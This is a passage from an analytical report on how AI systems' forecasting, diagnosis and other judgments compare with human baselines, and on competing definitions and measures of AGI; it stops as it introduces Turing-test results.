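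Metaculus, a forecasting platform, regularly compares a team of the best AI forecasting programs, or bots, with a team of ten professional forecasters. *FutureEval Spring Results* describes the spring 2026 round, in which both teams answered 99 questions. The bot team was made up of the ten bots that had done best on the bot-only questions. A typical tournament question was how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. Wilson (2026) gives the scores for every round so far in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*. A score of zero is a tie, and a negative score means that the professionals did better.

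| Round | Bot team's score against the professionals |
|---|---|
| July to September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October to December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January to March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April to June 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

If the two teams were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the last one about 94% of the time. That doesn't prove they are equal, because the margin of error may be large. According to *AI forecasting in 2026*, a synthesis of Metaculus's analyses, it was around ten points in either direction in the first four rounds. If it is still similar, one team could be several points better without anyone being able to tell. The best professionals are also still ahead of the bots individually. Four of the ten professionals beat every bot in the summer round, and professionals took six of the top ten individual places, down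 from nine in the spring.

A second comparison has a similar result but is easier to criticize. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically level with superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. The institute acknowledged that it had last collected the superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and used a statistical adjustment to compare them with the AI systems' predictions on newer questions.

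Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that these people had worked mostly alone and hardly updated their forecasts, while superforecasters normally work in teams and revise constantly. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a financial interest in the answer, but the objection is fair. Good Judgment also suspects that AI systems do well by copying prices from prediction markets, where people bet on events and prices serve as probabilities. On an earlier version of the test, GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the prices it was shown.

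Copying the market price would have been a good strategy for people as well. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) reports that, by August 2026, ForecastBench had tested 527 forecasters, including the superforecasters' median forecast, and none had reliably beaten the market price it was given. On those questions, matching the superforecasters takes little more than repeating the market price.

The Metaculus results are more convincing because the professionals answered the same new questions at the same time as the bots. They have also changed some minds, including de Neufville's. He had written that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters, but a year later, in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), he wrote that they were close. He works with an AI forecasting company, but he could also cite a public tournament in which AI systems held five of the top ten places at the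 time.

In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) goes further, saying that AI now equals or beats the best people on traditional questions. He adds that it isn't clear whether this extends to conditional questions, such as how an election result would affect the chance of a stock market crash. Most practical judgment depends on conditional questions. A surgeon wants to know how likely her patient is to be living at home in a year with and without an operation, but she will see only one of those outcomes. To score such estimates, a hospital would need many similar patients, ideally in a trial that randomly assigned them to surgery or waiting.

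### Diagnosis

Diagnosis is easier to score because the patient has a particular disease whatever the doctor decides. In 2025 Microsoft tested an AI system on 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The system started with a short description of the patient and had to choose which questions to ask and which tests to order before naming the disease. Its most accurate configuration diagnosed 85.5% of the cases correctly. Twenty-one experienced doctors averaged about 20% on the cases they tried.

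This large difference shows that the system is much better than a generalist working from memory, which is impressive, but nobody practices medicine that way. The doctors in the test were generalists who weren't allowed to consult colleagues, books or search engines, and a leading journal had published the cases because they were hard. A family doctor who met one of these patients would look things up and then refer the patient to a specialist.

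Outcomes also don't show what matters to the patient. If Sam, who dreads depending on anyone, declines the operation and his aneurysm bursts a year later, that doesn't show he chose badly. The closest thing to a test of how well a system weighs ends is probably whether people endorse its advice after thinking it over, knowing the facts and under no pressure. Even if they always did, that wouldn't show that the system should have the authority to decide.

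### Decisions that last for months

Most of these tests involve judgments that are over within days, while a shopkeeper's decisions go on affecting one another for months. If she orders too much in March, she may be short of cash in May, with nothing to show which of fifty decisions caused the shortage.

One way to test whether AI matches human judgment is to have it run a business. An AI-run shop in San Francisco reportedly lost about $62,000 in four months. This may well show poor judgment, but the total alone can't establish it, because the loss of about $15,500 a month could be mostly bad buying or mostly rent that someone other than the AI had agreed to pay. New shops run by people often lose money too. A fair comparison would give several experienced shopkeepers and several copies of the AI system similar premises and the same budget, since a single shop might do badly because of its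 location. The record of decisions would be more informative than the loss, because repeatedly reordering candles that nobody buys is poor judgment whether or not the shop makes money.

TasteVal gives some indication of how well models keep making progress on a long task, because its runs can last five days. The solution improved after the first 30 hours of computing in only 21% of GPT-5's runs, compared with 43% of the runs by the newer Fable 5.1. Some older models often got stuck on their first workable idea and just adjusted its settings. Fable 5.1's result is progress, but working for five days on one problem with a reliable score is still much easier than running a business for a year without one.

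Long assignments also require knowing when not to react. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, investors increasingly expected the US Federal Reserve to stop raising interest rates. Good Judgment reports that its superforecasters barely changed their forecasts and were right. One good forecast could be luck, but a test can detect this kind of steadiness only if it collects repeated forecasts on the same question.

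### The same answer by a different route

Some people think none of this evidence would be enough, because a system that reaches the right answers in the wrong way isn't judging. *What we risk when we confuse AI and human intelligence*, a Scientific American article by the computer scientist Walter Quattrociocchi, describes an experiment in which 50 people and six language models rated the credibility of news sources and explained their ratings. The models often reached conclusions similar to people's. But people appealed to facts they knew, past events and their own experience, while the models' explanations reflected patterns in language, such as which words tend to occur together. He concludes that models find correlations rather than make judgments.

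In *Decoding AI Judgment*, an early version of the research, Loru, Nudo and colleagues (2025) showed three models the home pages of 2,302 news outlets and compared the models' ratings with those of NewsGuard, a company whose staff rate news sites. The models identified between 85% and 97% of the outlets that NewsGuard considered unreliable. They agreed with NewsGuard less often about reliable outlets, and GPT-4o mini rated a third of those unreliable. When asked which words on the page had decided their ratings, the models often listed "Trump", "deep state" and "fake news" for unreliable outlets, and two of them often listed "local news" for reliable ones.

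This evidence about process is weaker than it looks. NewsGuard's raters also consider things like an outlet's policy on corrections, which may not appear on its home page, so the models may have relied on wording because they had little else. The words a model lists when asked may also not be the ones that influenced it. People's explanations have the same problem, since psychologists have often found that people give sensible reasons for choices that something else influenced.

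Quattrociocchi also claims that a model can't check its output against the world, which is true when the model answers from memory. But a model in TasteVal does check its output when it predicts an experiment will work, sees it fail and tries something else. This is a good part of what Smith meant by holding representations accountable to the world. None of these experiments tests whether the model cares about the result.

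Even when a system's answers match human ones, how it reaches them can matter, because that affects how it will handle untested cases. Loru and colleagues found that all three models wrongly rejected reliable right-leaning outlets much more often than reliable centrist or left-leaning ones. One plausible explanation is that certain political words are more common on unreliable sites, so a careful conservative newspaper that uses them gets rated unreliable too. A rater who checked the newspaper's record wouldn't make that mistake. And anyone who knew that a system rated sites as more reliable if they had neutral wording and local news could fill a propaganda site with both to get a better rating.

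The same reasoning applies to copying the market. A forecasting system that repeats betting prices will match good forecasters wherever there is a price, but it can't help a surgeon predict how her patient will do, because there is no betting market on that. Good Judgment describes a *Financial Times* test in which an AI system predicted interest-rate decisions as well as the markets did. Before one decision, the system's output explained that it had "relied heavily on market-based trackers".

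How a system reaches its answers also matters when people have a right to reasons. A court that sends someone to prison owes him an explanation, and it should give the reasons that actually decided the case. In other situations, it does no harm if a system works differently from people. Nobody minds that a calculator doesn't carry digits the way children learn to at school, because people have tested it on so many sums that they know it will get the next one right. So if we have tested a system widely, including on unusual cases and against people trying to fool it, we learn little more about how good its answers will be by studying how it reaches them. Without such tests, how it reaches them is some of the best evidence we have.

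### Which people to compare it with

"Human judgment" could mean the judgment of a typical person, a typical expert, the best expert or a group. The five surgeons estimated an 8% risk as 6%, 10%, 12%, 14% and 18%. If an AI system estimated it as 12.5%, its squared error would be about 20.

| Human baseline | Squared error | The AI system, at about 20, is |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the five surgeons' squared errors | 32 | better |
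| Median surgeon | 16 | worse |
| The five estimates averaged into one | 16 | worse |
| Best surgeons | 4 | worse |

The system's error is lower than the surgeons' average because one surgeon was very far off, but the system does worse by every other measure. Someone could therefore truthfully report that AI outperforms surgeons or that it doesn't, depending on the measure they choose.

The best expert is a hard baseline to beat partly because of luck. The expert who comes closest once may not do so again, and TasteVal's baseline benefits from this because it uses the best attempt on each problem. A group is hard to beat because averaging removes noise. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future* complained that it compared a single model with the median of a crowd of superforecasters, when a fair comparison would be one with one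 or crowd with crowd. That seems right, though a crowd doesn't always do well. In Metaculus's summer round, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08 against the professionals, far worse than the ten best bots.

The fairest baseline is usually whatever would happen without the AI system. A hospital that would otherwise rely on whichever surgeon is on duty should compare the system with a typical surgeon who has the usual charts and colleagues to consult, while a hospital that would convene a panel should compare it with the panel. The baseline changes as people's usual tools increasingly include AI. *AI forecasting in 2026* cites a study of 991 people whose forecasts became 24% to 28% more accurate with help from GPT-4 Turbo, a model from 2023.

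Typical experts can also be a surprisingly low standard. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed studies that compared clinicians' predictions, such as whether a patient would recover or a prisoner would reoffend, with those of simple formulas. As Goldfarb and colleagues recount, he and later reviewers found that simple rules often beat clinicians using unstructured judgment. A 2000 review of 136 studies found that formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. Clinicians did substantially better in only 6% to 16% of the studies, depending on the analysis.

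Some of the formulas were very simple. The psychologist Lewis Goldberg studied how well clinicians could tell psychotic patients from neurotic ones, in the terms of the time, from their scores on a personality questionnaire. His rule was to add three of the scores, subtract two others and see whether the result reached 45. It was right 70% of the time. The 29 psychologists and trainees he tested averaged 62%, and the best managed 67%.

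Judged by actual outcomes, a rule that only adds and subtracts five numbers outperformed every expert in the study, though nobody would say the rule shows good judgment. So when an AI system matches clinicians at a task like this, it may only mean that the clinicians were inconsistent. Researchers could find out by also testing a simple formula. If the formula beats both the AI and the clinicians, the test provides little evidence about whether AI has judgment.

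Meehl also described a case where a person should overrule the formula. Suppose a formula predicts, with 90% confidence, that a certain professor will go to the movies tonight. Someone who knows that he has just broken his leg should ignore the prediction. No formula can list every such fact, and noticing the one that matters is what people usually mean by judgment. But clinicians who are free to overrule a formula tend to do worse than the formula alone, because they treat too many ordinary cases as exceptions. A good test would therefore mix a few real exceptions into many ordinary cases, including some that only look exceptional, and count how often the AI system and the clinicians each overrule the formula when they should and when they shouldn't.

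## Artificial general intelligence as matching humans at essentially all tasks

People usually define artificial general intelligence, or AGI, as AI that matches or exceeds human performance at essentially all tasks. To apply this definition, someone has to decide which tasks count, how many of them a system may fail, and which people it has to match at each one. Even for a single task, the choice of people can change whether the system passes.

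### From a military forecast to a contract

The physicist Mark Gubrud seems to have been the first to use the term "artificial general intelligence", in a 1997 paper on nanotechnology and international security. METR's *AGI*, a briefing from an organization that measures AI capabilities, quotes his definition. He meant systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed", can reason with general knowledge, and are usable in "essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that would otherwise need a human intelligence. Most later definitions dropped the comparison with the brain, which concerns how a system works inside, and kept the focus on the tasks it can do.

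Few people noticed Gubrud's paper. In 2001 a group of researchers planning a book about machines with general abilities wanted a new term, because people were by then calling chess programs and spam filters "artificial intelligence". *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu, recounts that the group had already rejected "Real AI" when Shane Legg suggested "artificial general intelligence". Around 2005 Gubrud, whom the group did not know, joined an online discussion and said he had used the term eight years earlier.

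The book, edited by Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin, came out in 2007. Burnell and colleagues quote its description of AGI as systems with some "self-understanding and autonomous self-control" that can solve many kinds of complex problems and learn to solve unfamiliar ones. That description doesn't mention matching people. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), which Legg co-authored, attributes to Legg and Goertzel a definition that explicitly makes this comparison, describing AGI as a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people can typically do.

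OpenAI's 2018 charter defined artificial general intelligence as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This differs from matching people at essentially all tasks. A system that did 60% of paid work better than anyone would meet the charter's definition even if it couldn't do the rest, while a system that equaled people at every task but outperformed them at none would not. Morris and colleagues add that the charter's definition may leave out abilities without a clear economic value, such as emotional intelligence.

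The definition later had financial consequences. Microsoft began investing in OpenAI in 2019, and what it would receive depended partly on when OpenAI reached AGI. Huxiu's *事实上，AGI不会按照我们想象的方式到来* (2026) summarizes the terms from October 2025. An independent panel of experts had to confirm any claim by OpenAI that it had built AGI. Confirmation would end OpenAI's revenue-share payments to Microsoft. It would also end Microsoft's access to confidential research methods, unless that access had already expired in 2030.

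In February 2026 the two companies said that the contractual definition and the process for applying it were unchanged, in a statement quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's blog (Willison, 2026). A new agreement then removed the definition's effect. OpenAI (2026) announced on April 27 that the payments would continue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", and that Microsoft's license to its models and products would run through 2032. OpenAI said the agreement gave both companies greater predictability, and fixed dates are easier to agree on than whether a machine outperforms people at most valuable work.

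### What "essentially all tasks" leaves open

Suppose researchers test an AI system on 100 tasks that adults do, from writing a letter of condolence to changing a tire. Of these, 80 are desk tasks and 20 are physical. The system does at least as well as a typical adult on 78 of the desk tasks and can't do any of the physical ones. If AGI means matching typical adults on at least 95% of desk tasks, this system is AGI. The table changes one part of that definition at a time. The numbers are invented.

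| Change to the definition | Result | AGI? |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 78 of 80 tasks, 97.5% | Yes |
| Weight each task by the hours people spend on it | 85% of hours | No |
| Compare it with typical skilled practitioners | 60 of 80 tasks, 75% | No |
| Require it to match people nine times in ten, not just on average | 66 of 80 tasks, 82.5% | No |
| Require it to be as cheap and as fast as a person | 70 of 80 tasks, 87.5% | No |
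| Include physical tasks | 78 of 100 tasks, 78% | No |
| Require one system, when the 78 came from three separate products | 72 of 80 tasks, 90% | No |
| Allow 1% exceptions instead of 5% | 78 of 80 tasks, 97.5% | No |

The result depends heavily on how the list of tasks is drawn up. In the second row, the system fails at two tasks, managing a team and running a project for several months, which take up 15% of the hours people spend at their desks. These failures look small only because each counts as one task out of 80. "Running a project" could just as well be counted as fifty tasks, and the definition gives no rule for dividing it.

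A real model's results also depend on which tasks are on the list. 吴 (2026), in *AGI 怎样才算真的来了？*, reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a test of very hard mathematics, but 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam, which sets complex professional tasks, and 41.4% on AutomationBench, which is closer to ordinary office processes. These scores don't compare the model with people, but they show that a list of mostly mathematics would give a very different impression of it than a list of mostly office work.

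The list can also include tasks that an AI could learn but can't yet do. Morris and colleagues cite the AI researcher Murray Shanahan, who requires only that an AGI "can learn to perform as broad a range of tasks as a human". That seems fair, since people also need training before they can fly a plane. But this standard is harder to test, because the testers have to decide how much training to allow.

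The standard also depends on which people the system must match. A typical adult can't remove an appendix or speak Finnish, so a system that can't do either would match her at both. Comparing the system with skilled practitioners of each task fixes this, but no human has ever met that standard. A typical accountant, for example, can't play the cello as well as a typical cellist. A system that matched skilled people at essentially all tasks would have the skills of thousands of professions. Some definitions set the standard higher still. One collected in *Stop treating `AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) requires AI to perform all human cognitive skills better than the smartest humans.

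The standard a system has to meet includes how often it succeeds. According to Huxiu, the length of time GPT-6 Astra can work independently falls from 12 hours to 70 minutes when the required success rate rises from 50% to 80%. An employer might accept a 50% success rate for work that is easy to check, such as finding a bug, but not for running a payroll.

How much cost and speed matter depends on what the definition is used for. ARC Prize reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on its games with the standard harness, at a cost of about $26,000. That cost is central to whether AI will replace people who do similar work, but irrelevant to whether AI can learn an unfamiliar game. Speed can also be necessary to do a task at all. Burnell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car, which has to identify a hazard before reaching it.

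Most definitions of AGI leave out physical tasks. Morris and colleagues think that being able to do them makes a system more general but isn't required for AGI. The psychologist Gary Marcus in effect disagrees, since one of his five proposed tests of AGI is to work as a competent cook in an arbitrary kitchen. Leaving out the body is reasonable in a definition of *intelligence*, because someone who becomes paralyzed doesn't become less intelligent. But a forecast that AGI will do "all jobs" can't rely on such a definition, because jobs like nursing and plumbing include physical tasks.

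What counts as one system is also unclear. A company can put several specialized models behind one chat window and route each request to the right one, and users may never know. Burnell and colleagues recommend testing the whole system, including its built-in tools, because developers often don't disclose the components and nobody uses them separately. They admit that this is a bit like concluding that a person becomes more intelligent when given a calculator. Huxiu suggests reporting a curve instead of one number, showing what the same weights can do without external memory, then with it, then with search and other tools. Biologists do something similar when they chart how one genotype develops in different environments.

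Finally, "essentially all" allows some exceptions. Morris and colleagues expect the share of tasks a system must pass to be "a very high percentage" but probably not 100%, since people's abilities are uneven too. They decline to give a figure, and a figure alone wouldn't be enough, because some failures matter much more than others. Few people would notice if a system couldn't identify birds by their song, but one that can't tell when it needs help could spoil almost any long piece of work.

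### Levels of AGI

Morris and colleagues, who all worked at Google DeepMind, place each system on two scales instead of looking for a single threshold. Performance is how well the system does a task compared with people, and generality is the range of tasks at which it reaches a given level of performance. Their examples date from 2023.

| Level | Standard | Narrow example | General example |
|---|---|---|---|
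| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | None |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly | None |
| 4. Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue | None |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins | None |

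"Skilled adults" means people who have the relevant skill, so a system's English writing is compared only with that of people who are fluent and literate in English. A general system reaches a level if it meets that level's standard on most cognitive tasks, though it can be much better at some. In 2023, ChatGPT was Competent at short essays but only Emerging at most other tasks.

Separating generality from performance clears up some disagreements. In 2023 the AI researchers Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued that language models were already AGI because they could discuss almost anything and attempt a wide variety of tasks. Morris and colleagues can agree that the models were general while pointing out that they weren't reliably correct. Morris and colleagues also place two similar-sounding definitions two levels apart. They think Legg's definition best fits Competent AGI and the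 one in OpenAI's charter best fits Virtuoso AGI, the higher of the two.

The levels describe what a system can do under test conditions, whether or not anyone deploys it. If they depended on deployment, a law against AI doctors would lower a system's level without changing its abilities. Morris and colleagues recognize that ordinary use can fall short of a system's potential. They rated the image generator DALL-E 2 as Expert but thought it might be only Competent for most users, who didn't know how to write good instructions for it.

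The scheme conspicuously lacks a test. Morris and colleagues describe what a test should contain, including learning new skills and knowing when to ask for help, and they want people to keep adding tasks to it because nobody could list them all in advance. They don't specify which tasks it should include or how many. The generality scale is also crude because it has only two values, narrow and general. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) grades generality in levels instead, which makes room for a system that can do, say, all legal work but nothing else.

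### A score out of 100

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) went further in *A Definition of AGI* and calculated a score. They defined AGI as AI with at least "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". They divided this into ten broad abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed over many decades by studying which mental test scores tend to rise and fall together. Most major IQ tests now follow the theory. Each ability is worth up to 10 points.

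| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

Many of the tests are easy for people because they are designed to reveal missing abilities, not impressive ones. To test memory storage, you might ask the system to summarize the ending of a novel draft you showed it yesterday. Four points of the retrieval score are for not making things up, and GPT-5 got none of them. One sample question asks about Napoleon's strategy in his South African campaign, which never took place.

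The score measures what Hendrycks and colleagues call human-level AI, as distinct from AI that could replace the workforce, so it leaves out physical skills and specialized professional knowledge. They also reject profit as a test. Microsoft and OpenAI had reportedly considered AGI to be AI that could generate $100 billion in profit, but a narrow technology such as the iPhone can earn billions without being intelligent.

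The "well-educated adult" standard is stricter than it sounds, because a score of 100 represents someone who has mastered all ten abilities, which a college degree doesn't guarantee. The table doesn't include actual graduates' scores, which would be a helpful comparison. Burnell and colleagues likewise say that earlier tests of progress toward AGI generally lack robust comparisons with people.

The score of zero for memory storage also depends on what counts as the system. Hendrycks and colleagues describe long context windows and search tools as "capability contortions", in which a system uses a strength to cover for a weakness. They are right to warn that such workarounds are brittle. Putting a month of documents into the working memory of a model that can't learn from them is slow and expensive, and eventually the documents won't fit. But a system that can use a folder of notes to summarize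 yesterday's draft has done the task, so a definition based on tasks should give it some credit.

These scores are out of date, because OpenAI has released several stronger models since GPT-5 came out in August 2025. In *Do we already have AGI?* (April 2026), Todd expects that GPT-5.4 with a harness for long tasks would score higher, especially on memory. GPT-5 also scored zero on inferring unstated rules from simple feedback, and GPT-6 Astra has since done very well at games that require this. But there seems to be no official score for a later model. In August 2026, the web page that Hendrycks and colleagues maintain still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5. The closest thing to an updated score is AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), which compares GPT-6 Astra's published results with tests and frameworks that researchers have proposed.

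### An average of 57 and a minimum of zero

GPT-5's total of 57 is the average of its scores on ten abilities, which are 90, 100, 100, 70, 40, 0, 40, 40, 60 and 30 as percentages of the maximum. An average lets strength in one ability make up for weakness in another, so GPT-5's perfect score in mathematics partly offsets its lack of memory.

Other ways of combining the same scores don't allow this. The minimum is GPT-5's lowest score, which is zero. The geometric mean is the tenth root of the product of all ten scores, so a single zero makes it zero too.

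Which improvements count as progress also depends on the method. GPT-5's total would rise by three points if either its memory storage score rose from 0% to 30% or its auditory processing score rose from 60% to 90%.

| | GPT-5 | With better memory storage | With better auditory processing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 57 | 60 | 60 |
| Geometric mean | 0 | 54 | 0 |
| Minimum | 0 | 30 | 0 |

The two improvements raise the average equally, but one raises the geometric mean from zero to more than half of human level, while the other leaves it unchanged.

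Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, argues that the average exaggerates progress because weak parts hold back a whole mind, as they do a complex machine. A car with an excellent engine won't go far on flat tires. His measure uses a family of means, given by

*M*(*p*) = ((*s*₁^*p* + … + *s*ₙ^*p*) ÷ *n*)^(1/*p*)

where the *s* are the scores and *n* is how many there are. When *p* is 1, this is the ordinary average. As *p* falls, low scores pull the result down more. It approaches the geometric mean as *p* approaches 0, and the minimum as *p* goes toward minus infinity. Fourati averages the results for all values of *p* from −1 to 1, which gives GPT-5 24% and GPT-4 7%.

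He reports a geometric mean of 16% for GPT-5, not zero. This is partly because he uses an earlier total of 58, but mostly because he replaces any score of zero with a tiny positive number, since a single zero would make the whole mean zero. Using 0.0001% as the replacement gives the ten scores above a geometric mean of about 15%, while using 1% gives about 39%. No test could distinguish those two levels of memory, so the 16% reflects the choice of replacement more than anything about GPT-5.

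Using the minimum score can also underrate a person's intelligence. Helen Keller would score zero for visual and auditory processing, so her minimum and geometric mean would both be zero, yet Binet was right to call her very intelligent. Henry Molaison, the amnesic patient, would also score very poorly by this standard. A weak ability limits the whole only if nothing else can do its job, and Keller could read by touch instead of sight.

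Under a definition based on tasks, the importance of a weakness depends on how many tasks it rules out, and neither the average nor the minimum measures that. A system that can't hear can still do most desk work from transcripts, but one that can't store anything new, and has no notes to fall back on, fails at nearly every job that lasts longer than a session. The 10 points it loses in the average greatly understate that limitation. Hendrycks and colleagues accept much of this. They warn that a system with a total of 90 and no memory storage would be severely limited, and recommend publishing all ten scores along with the total.

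### Comparing each faculty with a sample of adults

Burnell and colleagues, whose Google DeepMind framework from March 2026 divides general intelligence into ten faculties, don't calculate a total at all. They propose a procedure:

1. Give the AI system a wide variety of tasks for each faculty. Keep the tasks private so that the system can't have seen the answers in training, and have an independent party check both the tasks and the results.
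2. Give the same tasks to a large sample of adults under the same conditions, with the same instructions and tools.
3. For each faculty, work out what percentage of the people the system outperforms, and present the ten percentages as a profile.

The sample should represent the adult population, except that everyone in it should have finished upper secondary education, roughly equivalent to an American high school diploma. Burnell and colleagues chose this level because many real tasks need knowledge people acquire at school. It is a more modest standard than "well-educated" and has the advantage of being measurable.

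They think a system that falls below the median in any faculty will probably struggle with some real situations, however good it is at the others. A system that is above the median in all ten can match at least half the sample in each one. Most adults would fail this second standard. If the ten faculties were unrelated, only about one adult in a thousand would meet it, since the chance would be one half to the tenth power. The real proportion must be higher, because people who are good at one kind of mental task tend to be good at others.

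Burnell and colleagues don't say that any profile amounts to AGI. They would want further scrutiny even of a system at the 99th percentile in all ten faculties, because no sample of people includes the full range of human ability. They also say that tests of faculties can't replace testing a system on the actual work. A surgeon with excellent memory, attention and reasoning might still be bad at surgery.

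The framework is still a plan and has no results yet. Several of the faculties lack good private tests. In March 2026, Google DeepMind opened a contest with $200,000 in prizes for tests of the five faculties with the largest gaps in testing, which Burnell and Kelly list as learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition. Judgment probably relies heavily on at least three of these, so an AI system could do well on most existing tests even if they measured little of what a hospital would want to know about it.

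### The objection that people aren't general either

All these definitions use people as the model of general intelligence. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, including the neural network pioneer Yann LeCun, argue in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) that this is a mistake. They say that evolution made people good at what survival required, such as walking, seeing and planning, and that we feel general only because we can't perceive our own blind spots.

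Their main example is Magnus Carlsen, whom many consider the greatest chess player ever. They argue that he isn't actually good at chess, since programs that aren't particularly difficult to write play far better, and that he seems brilliant because the rest of us are so bad at it. They conclude that people can't adapt to just anything, because even the best person in the world, after a lifetime of practice, can't play chess well by an objective standard.

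Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, reply that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence, the ability to succeed in every possible environment. They say a brain is general because it could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that real brains have limited time and memory, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. This answer is more convincing. A laptop with unlimited time and storage could also compute anything computable, so that ability can't be what makes people generally intelligent.

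They also appeal to the no-free-lunch theorem, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997. Under this theorem, all search strategies do equally well when averaged over every possible problem. For example, suppose there are three boxes in a row, and each either contains a prize or is empty, which makes eight possible arrangements. Someone who opens them from left to right finds a prize on the first try in four arrangements, on the second in two, and on the third in one. The remaining arrangement has no prizes. Opening the boxes from right to left, or starting in the middle, gives the same results. No strategy can do better, because you can't learn anything about the other boxes by opening one.

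Now suppose that whenever any box holds a prize, the left one does too. Five arrangements remain, and the person who starts on the left finds a prize on her first try whenever there is one. She does better because her strategy fits the way the boxes are filled. The theorem therefore shows that a learner can do well only by making some assumption about the problems it will face, and that an assumption that helps with some problems must hurt with others.

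The theorem rules out a system that does better than all others at literally everything, but it has little bearing on the definitions people actually use. It applies when every possible problem counts equally, and nearly all possible problems are meaningless jumbles that nobody will ever need to solve. In the real world, streets are usually where they were yesterday, and what worked on one patient often works on a similar one. A system can exploit regularities like these across an enormous range of tasks, although it would do worse in imaginary worlds that lack them. Even Legg and Hutter's measure, which includes every computable environment, gives much more weight to simple ones, so the theorem doesn't apply to it directly.

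In a second version of the argument, Goldfeder and colleagues say that a system dividing a fixed amount of energy among infinitely many tasks would have almost none for each. But the same learning can serve many tasks. A child who learns to read doesn't need to learn it again for history and then for chemistry. Only experiments can settle whether specialized systems still perform better in practice. AlphaFold is a good example of one that did, but GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose model that can also operate a computer, scored 97.6% in very hard mathematics.

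The simplest reply to the objection is that "general" means general over the tasks people care about. A general store sells what its neighbors need, and the name is accurate even though the store doesn't sell everything. Chollet says that human intelligence is general only in this limited sense. Goldfeder and colleagues call that a contradiction in terms. They expect to be accused of quibbling about words, and answer that words matter when they name the goal of an entire field. But "general" has this limited sense in most ordinary uses, and the Carlsen example doesn't count against it, because losing to a computer at chess shows a limit on how well a person can perform, not on how many other things he could learn to do.

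Their argument that matching people is too narrow a goal is stronger. No person can predict a protein's shape from its chemical sequence as well as AlphaFold can, and a definition of AGI that lists only human tasks leaves out such abilities. They propose aiming for "superhuman adaptable intelligence", meaning AI that can learn to exceed people at anything important that people can do and can also acquire useful skills that people lack. They would measure it by how quickly it learns new tasks.

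This approach has an advantage over a fixed list, because a system that learns quickly doesn't need to arrive with every skill. But somebody still has to decide what counts as "important", which people the system must outperform and how much training it may have. And if a system could learn to do anything important better than people, then once it had finished learning it would meet most of the definitions that Goldfeder and colleagues want to replace.

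## Whether AI already meets the definition

Some researchers think AI already meets a reasonable definition of AGI. In a February 2026 *Nature* commentary, Chen and colleagues use the usual informal definition, a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a person can, and conclude that current language models qualify. According to Daily Nous, they point out that we judge whether other people understand something by how they talk and solve problems, not by looking inside their heads.

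Philosophers call this an inference to the best explanation. You accept whichever hypothesis best accounts for what you have observed, as a doctor does when she diagnoses measles from a rash. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. When a person talks sensibly, solves unfamiliar problems and does well in several fields, we conclude that she has general intelligence, because that best explains her behavior.
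2. Current language models do the same things, often to a higher standard than we ask of a person.
3. We should judge people and machines by the same standard unless they differ in some relevant way.
4. So we should conclude that language models have general intelligence too.

Erika Johnson, writing for the University of California, describes the three levels of evidence behind step 2. The first is basic literacy and adequate conversation. The second is gold-medal results in olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The third is revolutionary scientific discovery. Chen and colleagues thought the leading models had reached the first two levels. They did not require the third, because hardly any people reach it.

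Much of their case for step 3 is that various differences between people and machines are irrelevant. They compare models' making things up to people's false memories, and point out that no individual can do everything either. They also argue that although whatever brainlike parts models have don't work like a brain, a brain may be only one way of being intelligent. Johnson quotes Chen's summary: "insofar as individual humans possess general intelligence, current LLMs do too".

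### What the Turing test showed

Part of the evidence for the lowest level is that a language model has passed the Turing test. Alan Turing proposed the test in 1950 to replace the question "Can machines think?", which he considered too vague. He predicted that by about 2000, an average judge would have no more than a 70% chance of telling the machine from the person after five minutes of questions.

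In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) ran the test much as Turing described it. Each judge exchanged typed messages with a person and an AI system at the same time for five minutes, then decided which was the person. Jones and Bergen registered their plan in advance and repeated the experiment with a separate group of participants. In some versions, they told the model to play an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang.

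The results below combine figures from PsyPost's *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans* and UC San Diego's *AI can seem more human than real humans*.

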